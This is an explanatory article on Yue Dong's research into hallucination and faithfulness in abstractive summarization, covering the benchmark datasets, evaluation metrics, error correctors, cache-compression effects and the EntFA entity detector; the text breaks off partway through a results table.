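# Yue Dong's research on faithfulness and hallucination in abstractive summarization

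## Faithfulness to a document and truth about the world

Yue Dong is a computer scientist at the University of California, Riverside, who studies automatic text summarization, the use of computers to shorten documents while keeping their main content. Modern systems write fluent summaries but often add information that is not in the source document. Since 2020, much of Dong's work has dealt with why this happens and how to detect or correct it. Some of the added information is false, but some is true and may even help the reader, so researchers need to judge whether a summary agrees with the document separately from whether it agrees with the world.

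Dong came to the field from clinical medicine and mathematics, and earned a doctorate in 2022 at McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, under Jackie Cheung. Two of the main papers came from internships: *Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization*, by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), at Microsoft, and *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, by Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), at Google. Dong's *Research Statement* (2022) describes the early approach as "generating then correcting", in which one model writes the summary and another repairs it. The slides for the thesis defence, *Text Summarization beyond Seq2Seq Models for Salience, Faithfulness, and Factuality* (2022), group the work by three aims: choosing the important content, staying consistent with the source, and staying consistent with world knowledge. Dong has taught at Riverside since early 2023.

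### How a summarization model learns

An extractive summary copies sentences from the document, while an abstractive summary consists of new sentences. Copying is simpler, takes less computation, and rarely distorts a fact, but Dong and colleagues note that abstractive systems had become more popular for their flexibility and varied vocabulary.

An abstractive model learns from pairs. Each pair holds a document, x, and a reference summary, y, which a person wrote. The model produces a summary one word at a time, and the probability that it gives to the whole reference is a product:

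p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Training adjusts the model to make the reference summaries more probable. The training objective does not measure whether the document supports each word. If the references regularly include first names that their documents lack, the model learns to add first names, and it will also add them when summarizing new documents, whether or not they are correct.

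### Supported statements, errors and additions

A summary is faithful if the source document supports its content. It is factual if its content is true of the world, whatever the document contains. A hallucination is content that a reader cannot infer from the document, and it may be true or false. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the document does not contain.

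Here is a short invented article:

> A fire damaged a bakery in Marseille on Monday night. Forty guests left the hotel next door. Twelve firefighters put out the fire in three hours.

Assume that the article is accurate. Four possible summary sentences then compare as follows.

| Summary sentence | Does the article support it? | Is it true? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve firefighters put out a fire at a Marseille bakery. | Yes | Yes | Supported statement |
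| Forty firefighters put out a fire at a Marseille bakery. | No; forty is the number of hotel guests | No | Intrinsic error |
| A fire damaged a bakery in southern France. | No; the article gives neither country nor region | Yes | True addition, or factual hallucination |
| A fire damaged a bakery in northern France. | No | No | False addition |

The article alone does not show whether "southern France" or "northern France" is correct, so a reader would have to know already or check a map or an encyclopedia. A summary can also be faithful to the article but factually wrong. If the fire really took five hours, a faithful summary would repeat the article's mistake.

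Inference and hallucination are harder to separate than the table suggests. Maynez and colleagues exempt anything that a reader can infer from the document, yet they count "President Obama" as a hallucination if the article mentions Barack Obama and the presidency without connecting the two. They class this hallucination as intrinsic, although the phrase is true. Dong's 2022 work mostly leaves out intrinsic cases and reserves the term "factual hallucination" for extrinsic content, such as "southern France" above.

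### Two news datasets

Most of the experiments use one or both of two news datasets, and how those datasets were built explains many of the results.

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles published from 2010 to 2017. Each article opens with an introductory sentence written by a journalist, typically the article's author. Narayan and colleagues used that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the document. One reference reports that a man and a child died after a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The article excerpt in the paper places the beach south-west of Lisbon and describes a middle-aged man and a young girl.

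A journalist who gives a politician's full name and office in an article's opening sentence has little reason to repeat them, so the document may lack both once XSum removes that sentence to use as the reference summary. When Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) collected human judgments on XSum for *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, facts such as first names were so often missing from the documents that people struggled to tell when a system had made an error. The researchers therefore put the reference summary back at the start of each document. Dong, Wieting and Verga later found that about 60% of the places named in XSum's references do not occur in the documents.

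CNN/DailyMail began as a test of machine reading comprehension. For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, along with the sites' bullet-point summaries. They blanked out one entity (a named person, place, organization, date or number) in a bullet point and had a model fill the gap from the article. They also replaced all the names with arbitrary codes, because a model trained on enough Daily Mail text could complete "helps you beat breast ___" without the article. This was an early attempt to separate a model's use of a document from its prior knowledge.

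Summarization researchers later joined the CNN and Daily Mail bullet points into reference summaries. The article is kept whole, and the bullet points mostly restate its content. Narayan and colleagues found that about 17% of the distinct words in CNN and Daily Mail references do not appear in the article, compared with 36% in XSum. For two-word sequences, the figures are about 54% and 83%. Some of these new words only paraphrase the article, but a model trained on XSum still learns from many more references with unsupported content. Results from one dataset are therefore weak evidence about the other.

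### What the automatic scores measure

Human judgment is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly compare systems by automatic scores. Three kinds recur in Dong's papers.

ROUGE measures word overlap between a system's summary and the reference summary. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. A summary can therefore score well even if it contradicts the reference. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and the same sentence with "not" before "writing". The two sentences have opposite meanings, but the longer one contains all seven words of the shorter one, so their ROUGE-1 score is 14/15, or about 93 out of 100.

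ROUGE compares a summary with a reference summary, not with the document. On XSum, a system that copies the document's first sentence is perfectly faithful, but Narayan and colleagues report that it gets a ROUGE-1 score of only 16. Copying the first four sentences of a Daily Mail article scores about 41. If an XSum reference contains a first name that the document lacks, a system can raise its ROUGE score by guessing the name correctly.

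FactCC is a classifier that compares a summary with its source document. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained it on artificial examples in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. For consistent examples, they used sentences from news articles and paraphrases made by translating those sentences into another language and back. They made inconsistent examples by negating a sentence or swapping a pronoun, number or name. On 503 summary sentences that the researchers labelled by hand, FactCC reached 74% accuracy, weighted so that both classes counted equally. Similar classifiers trained on general datasets for logical inference and fact checking reached about 52%, close to chance.

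The replacement names and numbers in FactCC's training data come from the same article. The classifier is therefore trained on errors like "forty firefighters", but not systematically on information added from outside the article, whether true or false. Kryściński and colleagues acknowledge that their method checks agreement with the document "without guarantee that the information is true".

Question-answering metrics take a longer route to the same comparison. QAGS, the version that Wang and colleagues built, works in four steps:

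1. A model generates questions from the summary.
2. A second model answers each question from the summary, and again from the article.
3. The metric scores each pair of answers by the words they share.
4. The average over all questions is the summary's score.

In one example, a rugby report credits Joel Moon with his first try of the season, while the generated summary credits Kevin Sinfield. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" therefore gets different answers from the two texts. On CNN/DailyMail, the QAGS score had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments of consistency, against 0.18 for ROUGE-2. On XSum its correlation was only 0.17, though this was still better than the other scores tested.

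The invented article doesn't say which part of France the bakery is in, so a question about this has no answer in the text, and "southern" and "northern" both lose points. FactCC has no better basis for telling them apart. Each of these scores compares a summary with either the reference or the document, and neither text settles what is true. Dong criticized the metrics even as measures of faithfulness to the document, writing in January 2022 that "current evaluation metrics for faithful generation are broken".

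### What human annotators found in 2020

Maynez and colleagues asked people to judge whether summaries were faithful to the source article and whether they were true. They drew 500 articles from XSum's test set and collected the reference summary and the output of four systems for each. Three trained annotators marked every span that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common.

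Even by that strict rule, between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination. The lowest figure, 73.1%, came from a system built on BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of general text. (Some later papers quote 64.1% for this system, but that figure counts only extrinsic hallucinations.) The reference summaries, written by journalists, did no better, at 76.9%. However, only 7.4% of them had an intrinsic hallucination, which misuses the article's own material, compared with 17% to 20% of the systems' summaries.

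In a second round, annotators checked the hallucinated system summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. For the BERT-based system, 26.9% of summaries were faithful and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. The other systems produced fewer true additions, and Maynez and colleagues attributed the difference to background knowledge from BERT's pretraining. Overall, they judged more than 90% of extrinsic hallucinations to be erroneous. They did not check the references, which they presumed to be true.

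That 90% figure depends on the unit being judged. Annotators passed or failed whole sentences, so one wrong name was enough to fail a summary whose other additions were correct. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022) judged individual entities in a newer model's output and counted more than half of the hallucinated ones as true.

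Maynez and colleagues also compared the automatic scores with their annotators' judgments. Every score they tested correlated less with factuality than with faithfulness. The best score came from an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. It had a correlation of 0.43 for faithfulness and 0.26 for factuality, compared with 0.20 and 0.13 for ROUGE-1. Their own question-answering score had correlations near zero for both, well below what Wang and colleagues had reported for XSum, though the two teams used different question generators and Wang's team had inserted the reference summary into the article.

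These percentages are dated. They describe small models from 2017 to 2020, all trained on XSum. Maynez and colleagues argued that a problem on XSum's one-sentence summaries must also be a problem for longer ones, which are harder to write. That inference seems too quick, because three quarters of the XSum references were themselves unfaithful and the systems had learned to imitate them. The study's more lasting contribution is its position on what a summary may contain. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on whether a summary may add true information that isn't in the document, and they favoured allowing such additions where they improve the summary.

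### Two meanings of "factual"

Maynez and colleagues had separated "faithful" from "factual" by mid-2020, but Dong's papers of that year still use "factual" to mean consistent with the document. Dong and colleagues describe factual inconsistency as "generating incorrect facts with respect to the source text", and their corrector takes its replacements only from that text. By this usage, "southern France" is a factual error. When one of these papers reports better "factual consistency" or "factual correctness", the gain is in faithfulness, and the summaries may have lost some true statements in the process.

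The 2022 papers use "factual" for truth about the world, and Dong's defence slides define faithfulness and factuality separately. Dong's *BENGAL Proposers' Day Lightning Talk* (2023) still follows the older usage, describing both the 2020 corrector and the 2022 knowledge-base work as reducing "factual errors", although the two measure error against different things.

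## Keeping a summary consistent with its document

In 2020 Dong worked on two correctors, which edit a finished draft summary to match its document. The draft can come from any summarization system, without retraining that system. Dong and colleagues' SpanFact edits only entities, which they regarded as a major source of errors, and takes every replacement from the document.

### Correction as question answering

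In one common form of question answering, a model reads a question and a passage, then marks the part of the passage, called a span, that answers the question. SpanFact turns a draft summary into such a question by replacing an entity with a blank, which is called masking.

One example comes from Gigaword, a dataset that pairs single news sentences with headlines. The source sentence reports 12 victims from a high school in central China, 8 of them killed and 4 injured. The draft headline was "12 killed, 4 injured in central china school shooting". If SpanFact masks one entity at a time, the correction runs as follows:

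1. A tagging program finds the entities in the draft, and SpanFact masks the first: "___ killed, 4 injured in central china school shooting".
2. A BERT model reads the masked draft together with the source sentence.
3. For each word of the source, the model computes one probability that the answer starts there and another that it ends there. The best span, within a maximum length, is "8".
4. SpanFact puts "8" in the blank and masks the next entity in the updated draft.

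The result is "8 killed, 4 injured in central china school shooting". The word "shooting" stays because it is not an entity, even though the source sentence does not mention a shooting.

Training requires no examples of errors. Dong and colleagues started with a BERT model already trained on question answering. They masked entities in reference summaries and trained the model to point to the same entities in the article. If the article lacks an entity, the model is trained to point to a marker at the start of its input. When it points to that marker during correction, the draft summary keeps its original entity.

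Masking one entity at a time leaves the others visible, and a wrong one can mislead the model. A second version therefore masks all the entities at once and fills the blanks from left to right. For blank number t, it combines two vectors:

z_t = W [h_t ; s_(t−1)]

Here h_t represents the blank in its context, s_(t−1) represents the span chosen for the previous blank, and W is a learned matrix. Each choice therefore depends on the earlier ones. The search tracks five candidate sequences at once, so an early mistake doesn't necessarily determine the later choices.

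The one-at-a-time version should do better on drafts with few errors, where the visible entities are mostly right and help identify the missing one, and the all-at-once version on drafts with many errors. The scores fit this, though the margins are small. The table shows scores for BertSumAbs, a summarizer built on BERT. The question-answering score is the team's own rebuild of QAGS.

| Dataset | Summaries | Question answering | FactCC | ROUGE-1 |
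|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Original | 72.7 | 76.8 | 41.7 |
| | One at a time | 74.9 | 78.7 | 41.5 |
| | All at once | 74.3 | 77.6 | 41.5 |
| XSum | Original | 12.8 | 23.6 | 37.8 |
| | One at a time | 23.9 | 23.9 | 36.4 |
| | All at once | 24.1 | 25.1 | 36.2 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the one-at-a-time version raised FactCC by 1.8 to 2.9 points across four summarizers and lowered ROUGE-1 by about 0.1 points. On XSum, the all-at-once version raised FactCC by 1.5 to 2 points across three summarizers and lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.4 to 1.6 points. Part of that drop probably comes from edits that replace names found in the reference summary but not in the article.

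The jump in the question-answering score on XSum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the corrector and the metric both use BERT models trained on versions of the same question-answering dataset to find answers in the article. The spans that the corrector selects are therefore likely to score well on the metric.

Dong and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare original and corrected CNN/DailyMail summaries. They used 50 pairs for each combination of summarizer and corrector, and three workers judged each pair. The workers judged the corrected summary more accurate in 29% to 38% of cases and the original in 11% to 19%. In most of the remaining cases they saw no difference. The percentages for one of the six comparisons add up to only 90, so they contain a misprint. The researchers did not run this comparison for XSum.

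The clearest test used the summary sentences that Kryściński and colleagues had labelled by hand for FactCC. By Dong's count there were 508, of which 62 were wrong. The one-at-a-time version fixed 18 of the 62 and spoiled 3 of the 446 correct ones. The all-at-once version fixed 16 and spoiled 4. The share of correct sentences, 87.8% before correction, then becomes:

- One at a time: (446 − 3 + 18) / 508 = 461 / 508 = 90.7%
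- All at once: (446 − 4 + 16) / 508 = 458 / 508 = 90.2%

The paper reports 90.74% and 90.35%. The second figure corresponds to 459 correct sentences, one more than the counts allow. The counts of spoiled sentences also exclude edits that shortened a full name to a surname or broke the grammar.

Even the better version left 44 of the 62 sentences wrong. Swapping an entity cannot repair a sentence whose verb or structure is wrong. In an example from XSum, the draft described a Muslim school accused of breaching equality law "by refusing to wear headscarves". SpanFact correctly changed "muslim" to "catholic", but the sentence still described a school refusing to wear headscarves. The model's input is also limited to 512 word pieces at a time, while the average CNN article has about 760 words, so the input may not include a name that appears late in a long article.

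SpanFact keeps an entity when no span in the source document fits, whether or not the entity is true. If nothing in the bakery article fits, "northern France" stays in the summary, and so would "southern France". Dong later argued that some unsupported entities should stay because they are true, but SpanFact cannot tell which ones. In the slides for the paper, the team listed errors beyond entities, and subjects not covered by question-answering data, as future work.

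### Artificial errors and real ones

The other corrector could in principle change any word. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, used BART, a model pretrained to restore damaged text, to rewrite the whole summary. To create training pairs of wrong and right summaries, they swapped a name, number, date or pronoun in 30% of the reference summaries they took from CNN/DailyMail, much as Kryściński and colleagues had done for FactCC. For example, they changed the number of people who had fallen ill on a cruise ship from "100 passengers and crew members" to 95, which the article gives as the number of passengers alone. They trained BART to restore the originals from the damaged copies and to leave undamaged summaries unchanged.

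The corrector restored the exact reference for 62% of 5,780 new artificial errors. It fixed only 11 (18%) of the 62 wrong sentences from real systems, and it introduced errors into 5 of 441 correct ones. The scoring cannot explain the gap, because the artificial test was stricter and required an exact match.

Cao and colleagues concluded that their artificial errors did not represent the variety of mistakes that summarizers make. Each artificial error was a single swap in an otherwise sound sentence by a journalist, so it could be fixed by reversing that swap, while real errors often need more changes. One system wrote that "147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition", mixing the death toll of an attack with the state of its survivors. The corrector changed 147 to 19, the right number of critical patients, but left in the 142 students, who were among the dead. Detection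 was an even bigger problem, as the corrector left 43 of the 62 wrong sentences unchanged. It also made some bizarre edits to correct sentences, such as changing "Nitrogen" to "Netherlands" in "Nitrogen causes a quick loss of consciousness".

The team also used the corrector to detect errors, counting any sentence it edited as inconsistent. They reported 83% accuracy, but this is not comparable with FactCC's 74%, which gives correct and wrong sentences equal weight as groups. The corrector edited 19 of the 62 wrong sentences and 39 of the 441 correct ones, so its accuracy with equal weighting is about 61%. Without that weighting, a detector that labelled every sentence consistent would score 88%.

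In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) found the same gap between artificial and real errors. They trained a BART corrector and a faster model that first flags a suspect entity and then picks a replacement from the most relevant sentences of the article. Both models fixed about 91% of artificial errors, but only a handful of the same 62 real ones.

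| Corrector | Wrong sentences fixed | Correct sentences spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| SpanFact, one at a time | 18 of 62 | 3 of 446 |
| SpanFact, all at once | 16 of 62 | 4 of 446 |
| Cao and colleagues, BART | 11 of 62 | 5 of 441 |
| Lee and colleagues, BART | 9 of 62 | 7 of 441 |
| Lee and colleagues, entity retrieval | 7 of 62 | 2 of 441 |

SpanFact's lead may come from its training. It masks every entity and predicts from the document what belongs there, so it never has to recognize an error. But it leads by only seven sentences, and each team judged its own corrections. The two 2020 correctors' published successes also include several of the same sentences. For instance, both changed "France's memorial day" to Israel's, and both replaced Valerie Braham with her husband Philippe as the victim of an attack in Paris.

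There is little independent evidence on how well these correctors work. In *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*, Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022) could not test SpanFact because its code was not public, but they trained a corrector by Cao's method and applied it to summaries from a BART system. The FactCC score fell from 76 to 50 on CNN/DailyMail and from 22 to 7 on XSum, although the score from a different consistency classifier barely changed. To make the artificial errors in their own training data more realistic, they used a language model to fill blanks in reference summaries and took its less likely answers as the errors. A corrector trained on these errors raised FactCC by 13 to 29 points for four older XSum systems, but by only 2 points for BART on XSum and not at all for BART on CNN/DailyMail.

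### What a compressed cache does to a summary

Later language models can summarize very long documents without a separate corrector, but they can still become less faithful to the source as they generate the summary. One cause is a technique for saving memory.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its attention heads, of which a model has hundreds or more, carry information from earlier tokens to the new one. Each head computes a key and a value for every token. To write the next token, it compares a query vector q with all the keys K, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values V by those weights:

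output = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. The model stores the keys and values so that it need not recompute them at each step. This store is the key-value cache, and it grows with the length of the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, *AnchorKV* (2026) puts the cache for 128,000 tokens at 16 GiB, as much memory as the model itself takes up.

Many compression methods therefore discard most of the document's entries before the model starts to write. In *Anchoring the Cache*, Fu, Luo and colleagues (2026), with Dong as last author, measured how this affects hallucination. They had another model, Claude 3.7, check each summary sentence against the document, and their hallucination score is the percentage of unfaithful statements. Earlier studies had mostly judged compression by ROUGE or final answers, which can hide the damage. *Does Accuracy Equal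 Evidence?* (2026) reports that on some mathematical and medical tasks, a compressed model can keep its accuracy while the reasoning behind its answers gets much worse.

Even with a full cache, later sentences contained more hallucinations than earlier ones, a pattern that *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) had already described. Compressing the cache made this much worse. The compression paper describes the largest effect both as a rise "by up to 3.36×" and as a score of 3.36 times the full-cache baseline, but only the first description fits its numbers. For Llama-3-8B on MultiNews, a dataset of news articles grouped by event, a chart gives effects of 336%, 278%, 222% and 92% for caches of 64, 128, 256 and 1,024 entries, with scores of 83.1, 72.0, 61.5 and 36.6. All four results imply the same full-cache score, about 19.1, if the percentages are increases, but four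 different baselines if they are ratios. The smallest cache therefore raised the hallucination score to about 4.4 times the full-cache level.

To explain the rise, Fu and colleagues looked at retrieval heads, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had identified in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking the model about it. They scored each head by the share of the hidden sentence that it copied. A head copies a token if its strongest attention falls on that token in the hidden sentence as the model writes it. Fewer than 5% of heads did this regularly. When Wu's team switched off the top-scoring heads, the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the hidden sentence's suggestion, a sandwich in Dolores Park. Switching off random heads had far less effect.

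Fu's team then tracked how much attention still went to the document, using the lookback ratio:

lookback ratio = attention to the document / (attention to the document + attention to the summary so far)

With a full cache, the ratio for the top retrieval heads stayed high throughout the summary, but with a small cache it dropped sharply. The measure comes from *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which used it to detect hallucinated passages. *Lookback Lens* averaged attention per token, whereas Fu's team summed it, so some of the reported drop may come simply from having fewer document entries left in the cache. For example, if a head spreads its attention evenly and the model has written 64 tokens, the summed ratio is 0.94 with 1,024 document entries in the cache and 0.5 with 64. The averaged ratio is 0.5 in both cases.

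### How HalluKV responds

HalluKV, the method Fu's team proposed, works while the model is writing. It builds on HeadKV, a compression method that gives more of the cache to important heads. HeadKV comes from *Not All Heads Matter* (2024), an earlier paper by Fu, Dong and others. HalluKV ranks the heads by retrieval score and takes the top 20%. For those heads, it deletes the keys and values of everything the model has written so far, so they can draw only on what remains of the document in the cache. The other 80% can still draw on both the document and the model's own writing, which keeps the summary coherent.

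The researchers tested six small open models from 2023 and 2024 on MultiNews and on GovReport, a dataset of US government reports. The table gives hallucination scores averaged over both datasets and all four cache sizes.

| Model | HeadKV | HalluKV |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43.8 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.1 | 32.4 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 28.5 | 29.1 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 29.5 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 29.0 | 27.9 |
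| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2 | 28.7 |

Llama-3-8B gained the most, at 5.5 points. Mistral-7B v0.2 got slightly worse on average, mainly because of its results on GovReport with the two smallest caches, so the paper's statement that HalluKV consistently beats the other methods is too strong. ROUGE rose slightly for all six models. AlignScore, a separate measure of agreement with the document, improved in all 12 settings the team tried on GovReport. Writing with HalluKV also takes 5% to 7% longer than with the other compression methods. Much of the damage from compression remains, as 56% of Llama-3-8B's statements on MultiNews were still unfaithful with 64 cache entries.

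The later experiments partly support the explanation. HalluKV helped more in the second half of a summary than in the first, as it should if drift towards the model's own text is the problem. The results for different shares of treated heads are harder to explain this way. Treating the top 5% of heads, roughly the share that Wu's team counted as retrieval heads, did not reduce hallucination. The benefit appeared between 15% and 30%, and treating 50% raised hallucination to 1.44 times the untreated level. The paper reports no run with randomly chosen heads, so it's unclear how much the benefit depends on picking retrieval heads. The ranking may also suit summarization poorly because it rewards copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the ranking can miss heads that retrieve information for paraphrase. *SGD-KV* (2026) instead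 selects heads by a test based on summarizing chunks of text.

In one published example, Llama-3-8B with HeadKV produced seven statements from a report on lobbying disclosure, and the checking model marked five as adding material from outside the document. With HalluKV, the checking model marked none as adding outside material, but it found three errors of other kinds. One sentence names the Federal Election Commission as the enforcing agency instead of the US Attorney's Office, and attributes a recommendation to the report that it does not make. That recommendation is also outside material, so the count of zero depends on how the checking model labels a sentence with two errors.

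HalluKV cannot restore document entries that compression has already discarded, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how faithful the summary can be. Two methods from August 2026 handle that loss differently. *AnchorKV* keeps every token in a compact, approximate form, and *Compression-Aware Abstention* trains a model to decline to answer when the evidence is no longer in its cache.

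## Telling true additions from false ones

The 2020 correctors were designed only to make summaries agree with the source document, so they treated true additions as errors. In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022) argued that some additions help the reader, and built a detector to distinguish true additions from false ones.

Their main example is a BBC article about a speech on asylum seekers by "Mr Juncker". A BART summarizer trained on XSum expanded the name to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article gives neither his first name nor his office, but both are correct and help readers who don't follow European politics identify him. Removing them would make the summary more faithful to the article but harder to understand.

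One argument against such additions is that someone reading a summary to learn what an article contains cannot tell which details the model added and has no source to check them against. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the additions improved readers' understanding.

Human writers add background for lay readers, which lowers their scores when summaries are checked only against the source document. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent language models by splitting each summary into single claims and checking the claims automatically. One of their five datasets pairs research papers with summaries for the general public. With only the paper as evidence, the human summaries scored 0.689 and the models averaged 0.741. When the researchers also allowed evidence from the web, the human summaries scored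 higher than the models. On the other four datasets, the human summaries scored higher with or without web evidence.

Some later benchmarks account for true additions. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), FaithBench annotators label a hallucination "Benign" if the article doesn't contain it but world knowledge supports it.

### Labelling 2,838 entities

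To learn how often additions are true, Cao and colleagues had BART summarize 800 random articles from XSum's test set. Two of the authors and three graduate students labelled the entities in the summaries. They judged each part of an entity separately, so "Juncker" counts as supported, while "Jean-Claude" and his title count as additions. They checked Wikipedia or Google Search when the article did not give enough information to decide.

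| Label | Meaning | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hallucinated | The article supports it | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Factual hallucination | A true addition | 441 | 15.5% |
| Non-factual hallucination | An addition that is false or that nobody could verify | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Material from the article, misused | 55 | 1.9% |

In one true addition, BART placed Keira Knightley's wedding in France, though the article named only Mazan and Provence. In a false one, it placed the 2014 Sydney siege at "the Waverley cafe" instead of the Lindt Cafe. The annotators agreed well on a subset of 800 entities. On average, 93% of annotators chose the majority label, and Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81.

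The paper's statement that more than half of the hallucinated entities are true holds only if intrinsic errors are left out. The share is 441 of 862 (51.2%) without them and 441 of 917 (48.1%) with them. But some of the 421 entities labeled non-factual may also be true, because annotators had to use that label when they found nothing online to prove or disprove an entity.

Dates were also more common among the false additions, making up 32% of them but only 9% of the true ones. People, places and organizations made up 73% of the true additions. BART learned dates less reliably, perhaps because a date often belongs to a single event, while a fact such as a politician's office recurs across many articles.

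### Two probabilities for each entity

The detector, EntFA, builds on the observation that BART gave many hallucinated entities a low probability. For an entity e in a summary, let c be the rest of the summary and S the source document. EntFA computes a prior probability, without the document, and a posterior probability, with it:

p_prior(e) = P_MLM(e | c) = ∏ₜ P_MLM(eₜ | e₁ … eₜ₋₁, c)

p_post(e) = P_CMLM(e | c, S) = ∏ₜ P_CMLM(eₜ | e₁ … eₜ₋₁, c, S)

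Here eₜ is the entity's t-th token, and the product runs over all its tokens. MLM stands for masked language model, in this case the original pretrained BART. CMLM is a conditional version that also takes the document as input. To train it, Cao and colleagues masked one random entity in each XSum reference summary and had BART restore the full summary from the article and the masked text. They expected the document to do little to raise the probability of a false entity.

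A third feature, overlap, is 1 if the entity appears in the document and 0 otherwise. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses the three features to find the 30 closest entities in the labelled training data and assigns the majority label. One such classifier predicts whether an entity is hallucinated, and another predicts whether it is true.

The bakery article from the first section, which mentions Marseille but no country or region, illustrates the steps. The numbers below are invented. The sentence to complete is "A fire damaged a bakery in ___", and each product is the probability of the first word in the blank times the probability of "France" after it.

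| Entity | Prior | Posterior | Overlap | True entities among the 30 nearest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| southern France | 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 | 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 | 0 | 24 | True |
| northern France | 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 | 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 | 0 | 5 | False |

Without the article, the two regions are equally likely. The word "Marseille" makes the southern one more likely, provided that the model's training texts linked the city with the south. EntFA does not look anything up, so it relies entirely on what BART learned from those texts.

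### How well the detector works

Cao and colleagues tested EntFA on 30% of the annotated summaries, leaving out intrinsic errors, and compared it with five other methods. Three of these label an entity hallucinated and false if the document lacks, respectively, a matching word, a synonym or a word of similar meaning. The fourth is a classifier pretrained on artificial errors. The fifth adapts a rule from *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020), a study of text generated from data. It labels an entity hallucinated and false if the document lacks it and its prior exceeds its posterior. The figures below are F1 scores averaged over both classes. F1 combines precision (the share of the detector's labels that are right) with recall (the share of cases it catches).

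| Method | Hallucinated? Accuracy | Hallucinated? F1 | True? Accuracy | True? F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 92.9 | 91.7 | 81.3 | 74.2 |
| Synonym overlap | 90.8 | 89.4 | 81.3 | 74.8 |
| Word alignment | 78.4 | 71.1 | 81.7 | 66.0 |
| Filippova's rule | 74.2 | 55.0 | 84.5 | 57.8 |
| Pretrained classifier | 86.7 | 81.7 | 85.8 | 75.1 |
| EntFA | 92.9 | 91.7 | 91.0 | 81.8 |

EntFA detected hallucinations only as well as a check for whether the word appears in the article. Leaving out intrinsic errors helped both methods, since a misused number such as "forty firefighters" does appear in the article. EntFA's advantage is in judging whether an entity is true. About 84% of the test entities are true, so labelling every entity true would give about 84% accuracy, higher than three of the five baselines.

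Cao and colleagues then removed one feature at a time. Without the posterior, the F1 score for truth fell from 81.8 to 70.3, lower than the score from word overlap alone. It fell to 77.2 without the overlap feature and only to 80.1 without the prior. Comparing the prior with the posterior, which motivated the design, therefore adds little beyond what the posterior contributes.

Sorting entities into supported, true addition and false addition is harder. EntFA identified 85% of the true additions but only 56% of the false ones, and 39% of the entities it labelled as true additions belonged to one of the other two categories.

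The team also converted the annotations by Maynez and colleagues into entity labels. On this second dataset, EntFA's accuracy in judging whether entities were true dropped to 78.5% and its F1 score to 60.2, compared with 71.0% and 56.4 for the best baseline. The drop is partly due to the conversion, which labels a correct entity as false if it lies within an unsupported passage of a false summary.

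The team scored each summary by EntFA's confidence in its least certain entity. These scores had a correlation of 0.27 with the human judgments that Wang and colleagues had collected on XSum, compared with 0.18 for the best competing metric. On another benchmark, FRANK, the correlation was 0.18, compared with 0.16 for the best competitor. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the judgments, though Cao and colleagues call it strong.

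### Retraining a summarizer with the detector

To keep a summarizer from learning false details from XSum's training references, Cao and colleagues had EntFA label the entities in them and then gave each word a reward:

- −r, if the word belongs to an entity that EntFA labels false
- the probability that a conventionally trained summarizer gives the word, otherwise

This is a form of offline reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a fixed set of texts instead of its own attempts. Each word's influence on training depends on the sum of the rewards from that word to the end of the summary. A false entity therefore also makes the model less likely to produce the words before it.

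The table compares the results with two alternatives. One is loss truncation, which drops training examples that the model predicts poorly. The other takes its reward from Filippova's rule instead of EntFA. FEQA is a question-answering metric similar to QAGS, and DAE is a classifier that checks whether the document supports the grammatical relations in a summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | True entities, by EntFA | True additions, by EntFA | FEQA | DAE |
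|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 45.1 | 82.8% | 21.4% | 25.9 | 34.6 |
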